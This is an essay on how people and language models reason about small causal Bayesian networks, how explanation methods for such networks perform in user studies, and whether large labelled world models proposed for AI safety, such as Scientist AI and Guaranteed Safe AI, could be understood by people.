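People don't usually turn on a sprinkler while it is raining, so someone who expects sprinklers and rain to be negatively related knows something that a simple network leaves out. Hall, Ali and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, but they doubt that such knowledge explains all the errors in their own experiments. A car breaking down and its owner oversleeping can each make the owner late for work, and there is no obvious reason for one to make the other less likely.

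In one experiment, 40 students read everyday scenarios and said whether a new fact made something more likely, less likely or neither. One scenario involved a friend who might be caught in a traffic jam because of an accident or road works. If we know the friend is in a jam, learning about road works should make an accident less likely. If we don't know whether there is a jam, learning about road works shouldn't change how likely an accident is. On scenarios of this kind, students tended to answer "less likely" in both situations.

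The students made a similar mistake with two effects of a common cause. Spots make a fever more likely because they suggest chickenpox, but if you already know that the patient has chickenpox, the spots don't change the probability of a fever. The students still tended to answer "more likely".

People may make these errors because of shallow encoding, in which they simplify the scenario and forget the third variable. They might remember "an accident or road works causes a jam" as "an accident or road works, but not both", and "chickenpox causes spots and a fever" as "spots and a fever go together". Both simplifications are easier to remember than the network and produce the errors above.

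Hall and colleagues tested this with causes that are needed together, such as water and light for a plant's growth. If people encode this shallowly as "water and light go together", learning that someone waters the plant should make them think light much more likely, whether or not they know that the plant grew. In an experiment with 28 students, learning about one cause had a medium-sized effect on judgments about the other when the students knew that the plant had grown, and no significant effect otherwise. Both effects were much weaker than those for spots and fever. This counts against shallow encoding, though the students' answers still depended less on the third variable than they should have.

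Some of the errors may come from how researchers ask the question. Hall and colleagues note that in earlier work, people who rated the probability of a fever before and after learning about the spots did not make the chickenpox mistake. Asking directly for the change requires people to remember the earlier probability while working out the new one.

### What the labels contributed

Every variable in these experiments had a plain name, and participants could usually see the causal links on the screen while they answered. In Rehder's experiment, for example, descriptions of all four links stayed on the lower half of the screen. Missing labels or a forgotten diagram therefore can't explain the participants' errors about how the variables behave together.

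The labels may have influenced which errors people made. With everyday topics such as road works and accidents, people reasoned as if one of two independent causes made the other less likely. With less familiar topics such as interest rates and trade deficits, they reasoned as if it made the other more likely. The studies also differed in their wording and in how people gave their answers, so the familiarity of the labels is only one possible reason for the different errors.

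Many researchers try to keep prior knowledge out of experiments on how people reason about small labelled networks. For example, they tell some participants that city life increases social mobility and others that it reduces social mobility, and give each group a plausible explanation. In the experiments by Rehder and Kolvoort and their colleagues, the topic made little or no difference to people's answers. The labels seem to have done no harm, but only because the researchers chose them so that nobody could rely on them.

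Familiar labels can help when a reader's knowledge agrees with the model. Beckmann and Goode point out that people who recognize a system can use chunks they learned earlier instead of working out its structure. They treat this as a problem for testing, since a good score may reflect what the person already knew. This is an advantage for someone who only wants correct answers, until the model differs from what that person knows, as when the garden's owner builds a roof over the pavement.

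### Language models on the same questions

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of question to compare four language models with 48 students from an earlier experiment. Each question concerned two causes of one effect. For example, urbanization and low interest in religion might each cause high social mobility, and the question was how likely one of these three variables was, given one or both of the others.

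GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present. The models' answers also varied more between topics than the students' did, which suggests that the models relied more on what they had learned about economies or the weather.

Later models did better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 combinations of model and settings explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 made no Markov violations. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 models in more varied conditions and also found that most explained away more strongly than people and treated independent causes as independent.

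The 2026 study also replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", much as Wentworth had suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way with or without meaningful names, and with or without irrelevant sentences added to the question. Smaller and older models were less consistent, although asking them to reason step by step often helped. The best models therefore did not need meaningful names for this task. The study has no matching results for people, because the students saw only the versions with meaningful names.

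Stronger explaining away isn't always more accurate. These questions gave no probabilities, so people and models had to supply their own. The table shows the correct probability of one cause, given the effect, under two sets of beliefs, assuming each cause is present half the time.

| Belief about the causes | Other cause absent | Other cause present |
|---|---|---|
| Each works 90% of the time and nothing else produces the effect | 100% | 52% |
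| Each works 50% of the time and other things produce the effect 30% of the time | 68% | 56% |

The gap is 48 points in the top row and 12 in the bottom row. The students' gap was about 10 points, so their weak explaining away could have been correct if they believed that other causes exist. Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did. They warn that relying more strictly on the stated causes, as those models did, could fail in real situations, where a description rarely lists every cause.

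That defence is weaker for the 32 example economies, in which low savings never occurred without one of the two causes. The correct gap was 40 points, but people's answers showed almost none. Beliefs about other causes of the effect also don't explain why people treat the two causes as related. For that, people would have to suspect that something affects both causes.

People's answers were far from random in these comparisons. Dettki fitted a small causal network to the students' answers on ten of the eleven questions and used it to predict their answers to the one left out. Across the questions, the predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the answers, and for up to 99% with the best models. A person can be quite consistent and still explain away too much or too little.

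### From three variables to many

People who make errors on three-variable networks will probably do badly on larger ones, because they misjudge the independences that make large networks manageable. In a chain of 100 variables, someone predicting a middle variable from all the others needs only its two neighbours and can ignore the remaining 97. Someone who makes Markov violations would let some of those 97 influence the prediction. Rehder found that a single irrelevant variable shifted people's judgments by nearly 10 points, and it is unclear whether the shifts from dozens would add up or cancel out.

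Success on three variables is weaker evidence than failure about how well someone would reason about a larger network. The joint distribution of retirement savings and its two causes fits in a table of eight numbers, and answering any question about it takes a few additions and a division. A person or a language model can learn the pattern for two causes and one effect and apply it correctly whatever the variables are called, without the large intermediate tables that make inference hard in a grid.

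*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models' performance changes as a distribution grows. The models received a list of how often each configuration had occurred and had to identify the most frequent one without running code.

| Model | Accuracy with 12 configurations | Accuracy with 54 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 21% |
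| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 96% |

Accuracy fell for every model, although the task only required finding the largest number in a list. Just six true-or-false variables have more than 54 configurations. The models' performance could also change when the researchers reassigned the same frequencies among the same labels.

The models in the table are small, and the better ones lost only a few points. Much stronger models have since overtaken them. A current model that can write and run a program could easily handle such a list, or a network of a few dozen variables with low treewidth. But it would do so by running an inference algorithm, and a person could do the same with the same software. Neither would need to understand how the variables behave together, and neither could solve a large grid that the software can't handle.

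## What explanation methods for Bayesian networks achieve

Software can compute a network's answer without showing users why they should believe it. In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011) give the example of MYCIN, an early program for medical advice. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as specialists' or better, but physicians hesitated to use such programs, largely because they could not explain their advice clearly.

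Bayesian networks have a milder form of the same problem. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) calls a network a clear representation of the dependencies in a joint distribution, but says its inferences are hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know probabilistic reasoning in detail.

In a 2002 review, Carmen Lacave and Francisco Díez divided the many explanation methods by what they explain:

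- Explaining the evidence means saying why the observed variables have the values they do. The pavement is slippery because it rained.
- Explaining the model means presenting what the network contains, for example in a diagram with thicker arrows for stronger dependences.
- Explaining the reasoning means showing how the software got from an observation to an answer, for example from a slippery pavement to a wet one and from there to the sprinkler.

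### Which causes to mention

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the first task with an electric circuit that has four gates. A working gate blocks the current and a defective one lets it through. Current can cross the circuit through gate A alone, or through gate B followed by either C or D. The probability that a gate is defective is 0.016 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D, and the connections sometimes fail. Someone observes a current at the output and wants to know why.

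The most probable explanation has to cover every unobserved variable, so for the gates it includes both that B and C are defective and that A and D are sound. That A and D are sound arguably explains nothing. In a network with hundreds of diseases, this method would also list every disease the patient doesn't have.

Choosing the most probable single statement is no better. That statement is "D is sound", with probability 0.70, but a sound gate does not explain why a current flows, and observing the current lowers the statement's probability.

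The most relevant explanation may mention any selection of the variables. It is the one with the highest generalised Bayes factor:

P(observation | explanation is true) / P(observation | explanation is false)

The observation multiplies the explanation's odds by this same ratio. The odds are the explanation's probability divided by the probability that it is false. The table gives the results for the circuit, calculated from the network's probability tables.

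| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after | Generalised Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is sound | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| B is defective | 0.10 | 0.65 | 17 |
| A is defective | 0.016 | 0.39 | 39 |
| B and C are defective, A and D are sound | 0.013 | 0.35 | 40 |
| B and C are defective | 0.015 | 0.39 | 43 |

Leaving out the sound gates raises the factor from 40 to 43, so the shorter explanation scores higher on the measure itself. The margins are narrow, though, and a reader who is given only the best explanation would not know that "A is defective" scores nearly as high.

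Another weakness of the most probable explanation is that it can depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Yuan and colleagues repeat an example by Solomon Shimony. Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. On holiday he usually goes hiking if healthy and stays at home if ill. The observation to explain is that he survives the holiday. If "hiking" is a single value, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, at 76%. If the modeller splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails, each trail gets less than 1%, and the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home, at 15%. In both models the probability that he was healthy is 84%.

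### Explanations that people prefer

Pacer and colleagues tested which formal measures agree with human judgment. Besides the two above, they included two methods that build an explanation one variable at a time. An explanation tree adds the variable that is most informative about the other unknowns. A causal explanation tree adds the variable that would most affect the observed outcome if someone set its value.

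The participants read stories about alien diseases or the ecology of lakes, so they had no prior knowledge to rely on. One network was a version of the circuit. In the other, a genetic risk factor and a vaccination affected whether an alien had a disease. In the first experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation of an observation. In the second, 165 people rated explanations the researchers supplied.

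The first two columns of numbers give the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the explanations and how often people wrote each one. The last two give a score for how closely each method's ranking matched people's ratings.

| Method | Written, circuit | Written, disease | Rated, circuit (maximum 7) | Rated, disease (maximum 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
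| Most relevant explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |

The measures that rely on an explanation's probability did worst. People seem to care more about whether an explanation accounts for the observation than about how probable it is. On the circuit, 43% wrote that B and C were defective and 40% wrote that A was, although A was the simpler and more probable explanation.

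All the correlations for the circuit were low, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. A method that returns one best answer cannot match people who split almost evenly between two answers. Another problem was that the causal explanation tree gave the same top score to all 38 explanations that were sufficient to produce the current.

Even a perfect match would only show that a method picks the causes people would pick. Someone who learns that B and C are probably defective would still need some grasp of the reasoning to work out how the probability of a defect in A would change if an engineer tested B and found it sound.

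### Following the evidence from step to step

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) explains a network's reasoning by tracing how evidence travels through it. The paper uses ASIA, a small network about lung disease in which travel affects the risk of tuberculosis, and smoking affects the risks of lung cancer and bronchitis. The variable "tuberculosis or cancer" is true if the patient has either disease. It affects the chance of an abnormal X-ray and, together with bronchitis, the chance of shortness of breath.

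Suppose a doctor knows that the X-ray is abnormal and that the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, and asks about lung cancer. With ASIA's standard tables, the method works like this:

1. Find the paths from each observed variable to the target. The X-ray leads to "tuberculosis or cancer", whose table connects it with both tuberculosis and lung cancer.
2. Calculate the effect of the first step. An X-ray is abnormal in 98% of patients with either disease and in 5% of the others, so the result multiplies the odds of "tuberculosis or cancer" by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6.
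3. Pass this on to the next table. With tuberculosis ruled out, "tuberculosis or cancer" can be true only if the patient has cancer, so the odds of lung cancer also rise by a factor of 19.6.
4. Take the logarithm of that factor as the strength of the argument. Here it is about 3.
5. Turn the steps into sentences, and present the strongest arguments first.

In general, the effect of a step is a ratio of two sums. For the numerator, the method multiplies a table by everything the argument has established about the variables leading into the step, then sums over those variables. The denominator is the same sum without that information. Sevilla and colleagues call the definition purely heuristic, but in this example it happens to be exact. Lung cancer has a probability of 5.5% before the evidence, and multiplying its odds by 19.6 gives a probability of 53%, which is the network's answer.

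The doctor reads that lung cancer becomes "strongly more likely". The program uses "strongly" for any strength between 1 and 10. With natural logarithms, that range covers multiplying the odds by anything from 2.7 to 22,000. The word also describes how much the probability changed rather than how high it is now, so a disease that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand has become strongly more likely but is still very improbable.

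The program can use a contrast to explain common effects, which people often misjudge. It first states what the doctor would usually conclude from "tuberculosis or cancer" alone, then adds that the doctor can be more certain of lung cancer because tuberculosis is absent.

### When two arguments belong together

When a doctor has several pieces of evidence, the program needs a rule for whether to explain them separately. Sevilla and colleagues compare the combined effect of two arguments with the product of their separate effects. The program presents the arguments one after the other if the combined effect is close enough to that product, and merges them otherwise.

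In their example, A and B are fair coin flips, and C is true only when both are true. C starts with a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true raises the probability to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, which multiplies the odds by 3. Learning only that B is true has the same effect. If the two arguments were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 9 and give 75%. But C is certain once both are true, so the program has to present them as a single argument.

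In the example of the disease with twenty symptoms, by contrast, a reader can consider one symptom at a time without being misled, because the symptoms are independent given the disease. Each symptom multiplies the odds of the disease by 0.8/0.1, or 8, so two symptoms multiply them by exactly 64.

This test deals directly with the interactions that make joint distributions hard to summarise, but it takes a lot of computation. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and every combination of paths is a candidate for merging. Twenty paths have over a million combinations. The program can therefore limit the length of the paths and the number it combines. Sevilla and colleagues recommend combining at most two, which leaves 210 candidates for twenty paths.

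Sevilla and colleagues compared the method with an approximate inference algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with 200 runs per network on randomly chosen evidence and targets. The mean error in the probability ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was at least 0.92, so the method usually got the order right. It tended to overstate the strength of arguments. Computing time rose steeply with size and treewidth, and they recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of 2.

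### Complete or short

An explanation that included every argument would soon be too long to read, but leaving arguments out can mislead the reader. Suppose twenty independent findings each multiply the odds of a disease by 1.3. The program would describe each effect as weak, but together they multiply the odds by 190 and raise a probability of 1% to 66%. If the program shows only five of them, the explanation accounts for a rise to only 3.6%.

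Limiting how many paths can be combined can hide even more. Suppose three switches control one lamp, and flipping any of them changes whether it is on. Knowing the positions of only one or two switches leaves a 50% chance that the lamp is on, so every argument from one or two switches has a strength of zero. Knowing all three determines whether the lamp is on. A program that combines at most two paths would never try all three, so it would have no argument to explain a jump from 50% to 100%.

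Some participants in Sevilla and colleagues' study found the step-by-step text too detailed, while others found the details useful. A program could serve both groups by showing a condensed version first and giving the steps on request, as the forum post *A framework to explain Bayesian models* suggests for factor arguments. This helps with length, but readers can only request steps that the program has found.

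Naik and Turán propose that users first specify what kind of explanation they want, such as arguments for and against a conclusion in a court case. The designer then has to produce explanations of that kind or show that it can't be done. Their proposal allows that the explanations a user would find clear may take too much computation to produce.

### Pictures that respond

Explanations of the model often use graphics. Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, showed 26 people scatter plots of every pair of variables in three models. Only half could also draw a box around a range of one variable's values and watch the distributions of the others change. Everyone answered the same 19 questions about how the variables were related.

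Only the outcome of each model had a meaningful name, such as "temperature" or "reaction time". The other variables were called a, b, c and so on, so participants had to learn the relationships from the plots.

Interaction made little difference when one variable set the average or spread of another, but it helped more with unfamiliar structures. In the second model, a random number lay between a − c and a + c and was unrelated to b. The conical shape of the plot of b against the random number may have suggested a relationship to people who could only look at it. People who could select ranges of values were better at seeing that there was none. They were also better at recognising a hierarchy in the third model.

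On one question about the third model, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group with interactive plots was noticeably more confident. Taka and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on probability problems in which interactive diagrams either did not help or made people's answers worse. Each group in their own study had only 13 people, so the results justify testing such tools further, rather than relying on them.

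Plotting every pair of variables takes up a lot of space when there are many. Champion and Elkan instead draw each variable as a small pie chart that shows its distribution under one set of observations, with a ring around it for a second set, so a reader can quickly see which distributions differ. A filter removes variables that matter little to the comparison. They demonstrated this approach on a network of 67 variables.

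Because the picture compares the distributions of single variables, it can miss changes in how variables behave together. In the hall with two switches, learning that the left switch is up leaves a 50% chance that the right switch is up and a 50% chance that the lamp is on. Neither chart would change, so a filter based on such changes would hide both variables. But the lamp was independent of the right switch before, and now it is on exactly when that switch is down.

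### How users rate explanations

Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people who worked in computer science and engineering, and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The remaining 21 compared factor arguments with two alternatives. The baseline showed how the probability had changed and what the network looked like before and after. An "incremental" method by Kyrimi and colleagues sorted the evidence into factors that supported the change and those that didn't. Participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5.

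| Statement | Baseline | Factor arguments | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is easy to follow | 3.63 | 3.83 | 2.93 |
| It helped me understand how and why the probabilities changed | 3.24 | 4.10 | 3.15 |

Factor arguments did significantly better than both alternatives on the second statement, but were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the network's output given different evidence. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, because people can feel confident while making the errors typical of reasoning about small networks.

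A larger study has the same limitation. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín showed factor arguments to 124 people with varied occupations. They analysed the answers of 88, having excluded the others mainly for failing a short quiz or finishing too fast. The participants saw part of a car insurance network. In one scenario, the evidence raised the probability of severe damage to a car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Before seeing an explanation, most found the prediction clear but said they needed an explanation. Afterwards, most agreed strongly that the explanation had helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

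Everyone saw the prediction first and the explanation second, so there was no separate comparison group. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the network is trustworthy, and the study didn't include a faulty network to test whether the explanations would reveal its faults.

The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several people asked why the program had split the evidence into these paths, and why medical costs appeared in one path but not in another. Others noticed that the text and the picture did not match. According to the text of one argument, the evidence "weakly" raised the likelihood of severe damage, but the picture showed only the probabilities after all the evidence had taken effect. Both kinds of comment concern places where the method does not show how it treats joint effects.

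Butz and colleagues compared four explanation methods with the plain network. Their 20 participants, 17 of whom had little or no knowledge of Bayesian networks, worked on a murder case. The methods were a tree of arguments, competing stories about the crime, a presentation of the evidence at three levels of detail, and a description in words of the most probable explanation.

The plain network did surprisingly well. Participants named it and the stories as the easiest to understand, and 11 said the network gave the most insight, compared with four for the stories. With the three-level method, 13 people could not reach a conclusion. Some methods added elements that themselves needed explaining, such as colours without a key or the label "infinite".

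The stories had an advantage because the example came from the researchers who developed the story method. As in the other studies, the results show what participants thought they understood.

### Whether users answer correctly

*Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), the journal successor to that study, again asked people how well they understood four kinds of explanation. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025), Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues describe it as the only earlier user study in this area to measure comprehension as well as opinions. Their own study gave 124 people test questions with right and wrong answers.

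One of their networks concerns "Dermascare", an invented skin condition. Visiting Podunk Beach can cause it, and so can Dunkalot Sunscreen, which beachgoers are more likely to use. The condition can cause bruising and peeling skin, and a genetic mutation can also cause peeling.

Each network came in two versions with the same names and arrows but different probability tables. In one version, learning that someone used the sunscreen matters mostly because it suggests that they went to the beach. In the other, the direct effect of the sunscreen matters more. Participants could not tell from the names which version they had, so they could not get the right answers from common sense alone.

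Participants saw either a plain interface or one with added text, pictures or both. The explanations described how much each observation changed the probability of the condition, given all the others. For example, finding out about the sunscreen raised the probability by 28 percentage points, combining a rise of 32 through the beach path with a fall of 4 through the direct path. The explanations also covered interactions, for instance by describing what peeling would suggest if nobody knew about the mutation.

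All three kinds of explanation helped with three types of question. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with an explanation than with the plain interface.

| Question about | Text | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one observation | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Observations that interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The paths behind an effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

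These are large effects, and much better evidence than ratings. However, participants could find most of the answers in the explanations. One question was how much the sunscreen finding raised the probability of the condition by way of the beach, and the explanation contained the answer, "greatly increases". The results show that people could find and read a statement about the network.

A fourth type of question required an inference that the explanation did not make. One asked what would happen to the probability of the skin condition if the person turned out to have eaten an ice cream that beach visitors often buy. The explanation covered the path from the beach to the condition, but participants had to add the link from ice cream to the beach themselves. None of the explanations made a detectable difference on these questions.

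There were only three such questions, and most participants were new to Bayesian networks. Nyberg and colleagues think the training was too short for participants to do well on these questions, so longer practice might help. But so far the explanations have improved something closer to lookup than to prediction, and prediction is the harder and more useful skill.

The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, following templates that a program could later use. They consider the approach suitable only for small networks, because it describes the effect of every arrow on a path and every interaction by comparing it with an imagined alternative. For a large network, it would give the reader too much detail, as factor arguments do.

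### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write more natural text than templates and can answer follow-up questions. Nyberg and colleagues call them a natural next step, but warn that without good training and checks they could misrepresent a network's inferences. Such errors might be harder to spot when the explanation is fluent.

In doctoral research described in *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks Construction and Explanation using Natural Language*, Babakov used language models to help build a network, then gave explanations of it to real users and collected their feedback. Feedback can improve the wording of the explanations, but it doesn't show whether users can predict the network's answers. A better test would score users on new questions and keep the variable names while changing the probability tables, as Nyberg and colleagues did.

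A language model can explain a result more completely when it is given a graph of how the reasons for that result are connected. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) studies a related problem, how to explain to users why a program that searches for the best plan under many constraints did not choose another plan. The language model was given either a bare set of conflicting constraints or a graph that showed how the reasons were connected. In one application, the graph raised the average completeness of the explanations from 64% to 84% and made them 32% longer. In another, completeness rose from 69% to 85%.

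The language model could give all the reasons in an explanation without the graph only when there were fewer than five. For a Bayesian network, an inference program would have to supply the equivalent of that graph, and the same growth in paths and combinations that limits factor arguments to small networks would limit the program too.

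## Whether a labelled model of the whole world could be understood

Explanation methods already work poorly on Bayesian networks with a few dozen variables. Some AI safety researchers hope to build very capable AI around an explicit probabilistic world model, a representation of how the world is and what will happen. They expect such a system to be easier to check than an ordinary neural network. Its world model would need far more variables than MUNIN, a Bayesian network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, which has 1,041.

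### Variables named by sentences

One such proposal is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design in which a world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each sample from the world model is a piece of a causal model. It contains some statements about the world, their truth values, and the direct causal links between them.

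*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and more formal version. Each variable's name is a full sentence, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and the variable is true exactly when the sentence is. "Hello!" can't name a variable because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" can. There is no limit to the number of sentences that can be names.

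The design also separates facts from claims. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can enter the training data as a fact. When the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the society said so in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a separate latent variable, with its own sentence and probability.

A neural network called the Predictor answers questions with probabilities. It can answer directly or use suggestions from a second model, the Explainer. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close this winter. With invented numbers, the longer route works like this:

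1. The Explainer proposes a latent statement that may matter: "The steel is badly corroded."
2. The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.20.
3. The Predictor gives closure a probability of 0.70 if the steel is corroded and 0.05 if it isn't.
4. The system averages over the two cases: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18.

The user sees the statement about corrosion along with the answer. If the Predictor's direct answer had been 0.10, it would have conflicted with that statement, and training is meant to remove such conflicts. But the user can't see how the neural network arrived at 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05.

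Bengio and colleagues say that a person could ask about any latent variable that words can express and could inspect the statements the Explainer uses, but they don't say that anyone could survey the whole distribution. They write that, in practice, the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent joint distribution. For example, it might give rain tomorrow a probability of 30% and rain with wind tomorrow 35%, which no joint distribution allows. A causal model would have too many variables to write out as a list of equations, so they treat it as a program that produces the equation for any variable on request.

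This design assumes that each variable has the same meaning as the sentence that labels it. The argument for this assumption is that the same sentence has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions from many sources, so a variable with a different hidden meaning would explain the data badly. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing the assumption in any real system, but some ambiguities would survive every such test. For example, mass in kilograms could determine mass in pounds or the other way round, much as the arrow between infection and test result could point either way.

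The neural network could also contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, so Bengio and colleagues think the problem of extracting what a model has learned is only partly solved. Their paper sets requirements for a system that nobody has built yet, and does not give a finished algorithm for sorting raw text into facts and claims.

### Guarantees that hold inside a model

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines by three components. A world model describes the AI system's environment, a safety specification states a property the system should have, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property according to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. These requirements concern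 coverage, and a model could meet them even if nobody could interpret its variables.

Such a guarantee can fail when the model is wrong, as the garden network shows. Suppose the specification is that the pavement is slippery on fewer than 40% of nights. The network gives 38%, so a verifier could prove that the model meets it. But if the town has icy winters, and a dry pavement is slippery on 25% of winter nights instead of 5%, the true figure is 42%. The proof is still correct about the model, but the real pavement does not meet the specification. A cautious modeller could set the probability of a slippery pavement to 25% for every dry night. The network would then give 48%, and the verifier would refuse the guarantee.

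Labels can help a reader notice that a model is missing a variable, but the reader still has to think of what is missing. Someone who reads the names "season", "sprinkler", "rain", "wet" and "slippery" may notice that none of them represents ice. Reading five names takes a few seconds, but no one could read a billion, so a missing variable in a model that large would be hard to notice.

People may not need to build the world model by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems build a symbolic summary of their environment as they explore it, so that the models they learn both predict well and allow formal analysis. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error such a summary introduces. This approach would let a computer check more of the model, but a person would still have to find out what the learned symbols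 refer to.

### How many parts everyday knowledge needs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued since 2022 that a world model good enough for human-level AI will be unreadable by default, whatever mathematics it uses. Such a model would need to include ordinary facts, such as that tyres are usually black, that some aren't, and that black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. It would also need rules of etiquette and hunches about which inequality to try on a mathematical problem. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 adjustable numbers would have fewer than nine per word, which Byrnes considers far too few.

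If people write all this knowledge down by hand, the result is too long and complicated for anyone to follow. Byrnes gives the example of Cyc, a project that tried to encode everyday knowledge this way. If an algorithm learns the knowledge instead, the algorithm may be short and clear while the model it produces is not. This was already true of GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers.

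In 2025, Byrnes asked whether anyone would feel better about an unlabelled causal graph with 175 billion arrows, listed in entries like "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034". Someone who knows the rules of Bayesian networks could say what kind of statement this is, but would learn nothing from it about real things such as tyres.

Labels would be hard to supply. A person who labelled one node every ten seconds without a break would need 317 years to label a billion. Byrnes also doubts that English has names for everything in an expert's head, such as the physicist Edward Witten's intuitions about mathematics or Martin Luther King's about a speech. Scientist AI deals with this by allowing only variables that can be named in a sentence. But to match such experts, the system would need an equivalent of their unnamed intuitions, presumably in the neural network that computes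 the probabilities.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is more optimistic about the size of a world model, arguing that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but no computer can play it perfectly. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to calculate the exact properties of molecules is intractable.

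This may be right about physics, but it doesn't remove Byrnes's difficulty. Nobody can tell from the laws of physics what colour tyres usually are, so a system has to store that fact or derive it by a calculation that no person could follow. The model's scope therefore matters a great deal. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's earlier description of Scientist AI doesn't explicitly define this scope, and that the world model may have to include people's social and mental lives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the methods for generating causal theories had so far worked only on short theories about particular domains.

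### Fewer parts and known algorithms

Critics of Byrnes reply that a probabilistic model can often do the same task with fewer parts than a neural network. Byrnes accepts this, but still expects a human-level model to need millions, billions or trillions of parts. Even a model reduced from a trillion parts to a billion would take 32 years to read at one part per second. One commenter guessed that turning a neural network into a fully labelled and slightly simpler Bayesian network would provide between one and five units of progress in interpretability, on a scale where people would need 1,000 before they could rely on large models for critical decisions.

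Probabilistic programming represents models as programs that make random choices. A researcher in the field argued that a learned model can have an understandable structure even if its variables have uninformative names, because designers can limit the kinds of structure it learns. For example, one system for analysing measurements over time builds every model from parts such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle or an abrupt change. A user can then ask how probable it is that the measurements follow a cycle.

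Byrnes agrees that this works for small models but doubts it will work for one perhaps a billion times more complicated. Neither side has a system of that size to test. The researcher also expected language models to help with naming, since they can already suggest meaningful names for variables in obscure computer code.

Another reply is that people who build a Bayesian network directly already know how its answers are calculated. With a neural network, researchers have to work out both what knowledge it stores and how it uses that knowledge. If they discovered that it was running a familiar inference algorithm on a huge Bayesian network, that would be great progress, even if they couldn't understand the Bayesian network itself. People who build the Bayesian network directly have less to inspect, because an algorithm such as variable elimination only multiplies and adds, and can't carry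 out some other computation that nobody intended.

Wentworth, whose argument about labels started the discussion, partly accepted this. But the advantage depends on whether a known algorithm can handle the model. Exact inference becomes infeasible when treewidth is high, so Scientist AI uses a neural network to approximate the answers. Its overseers would again have to ask what the neural network is computing.

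### Models that people design

The researcher in probabilistic programming gave the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering program RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as examples of large models of the world that are far more interpretable than neural networks. No single person could understand every part of any of them, but people still design, repair and improve them.

These examples show that understanding can be divided among many people. This is easier when somebody chose a purpose for each part of the program, and when users ask a limited range of questions, as they usually do, such as how many people in a city will be infected by March. Byrnes doubts that interpretable models can be sufficient for human-level AI, though he doesn't dispute that they can be useful. A model learned from data also has no engineer who can explain why a part is there.

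A related reply is that people can keep a complicated system checkable by restricting how they build it. Programmers who use a suitable language and style can often prove that their software is secure, while someone who downloads an unknown program may be unable to prove even simple things about it.

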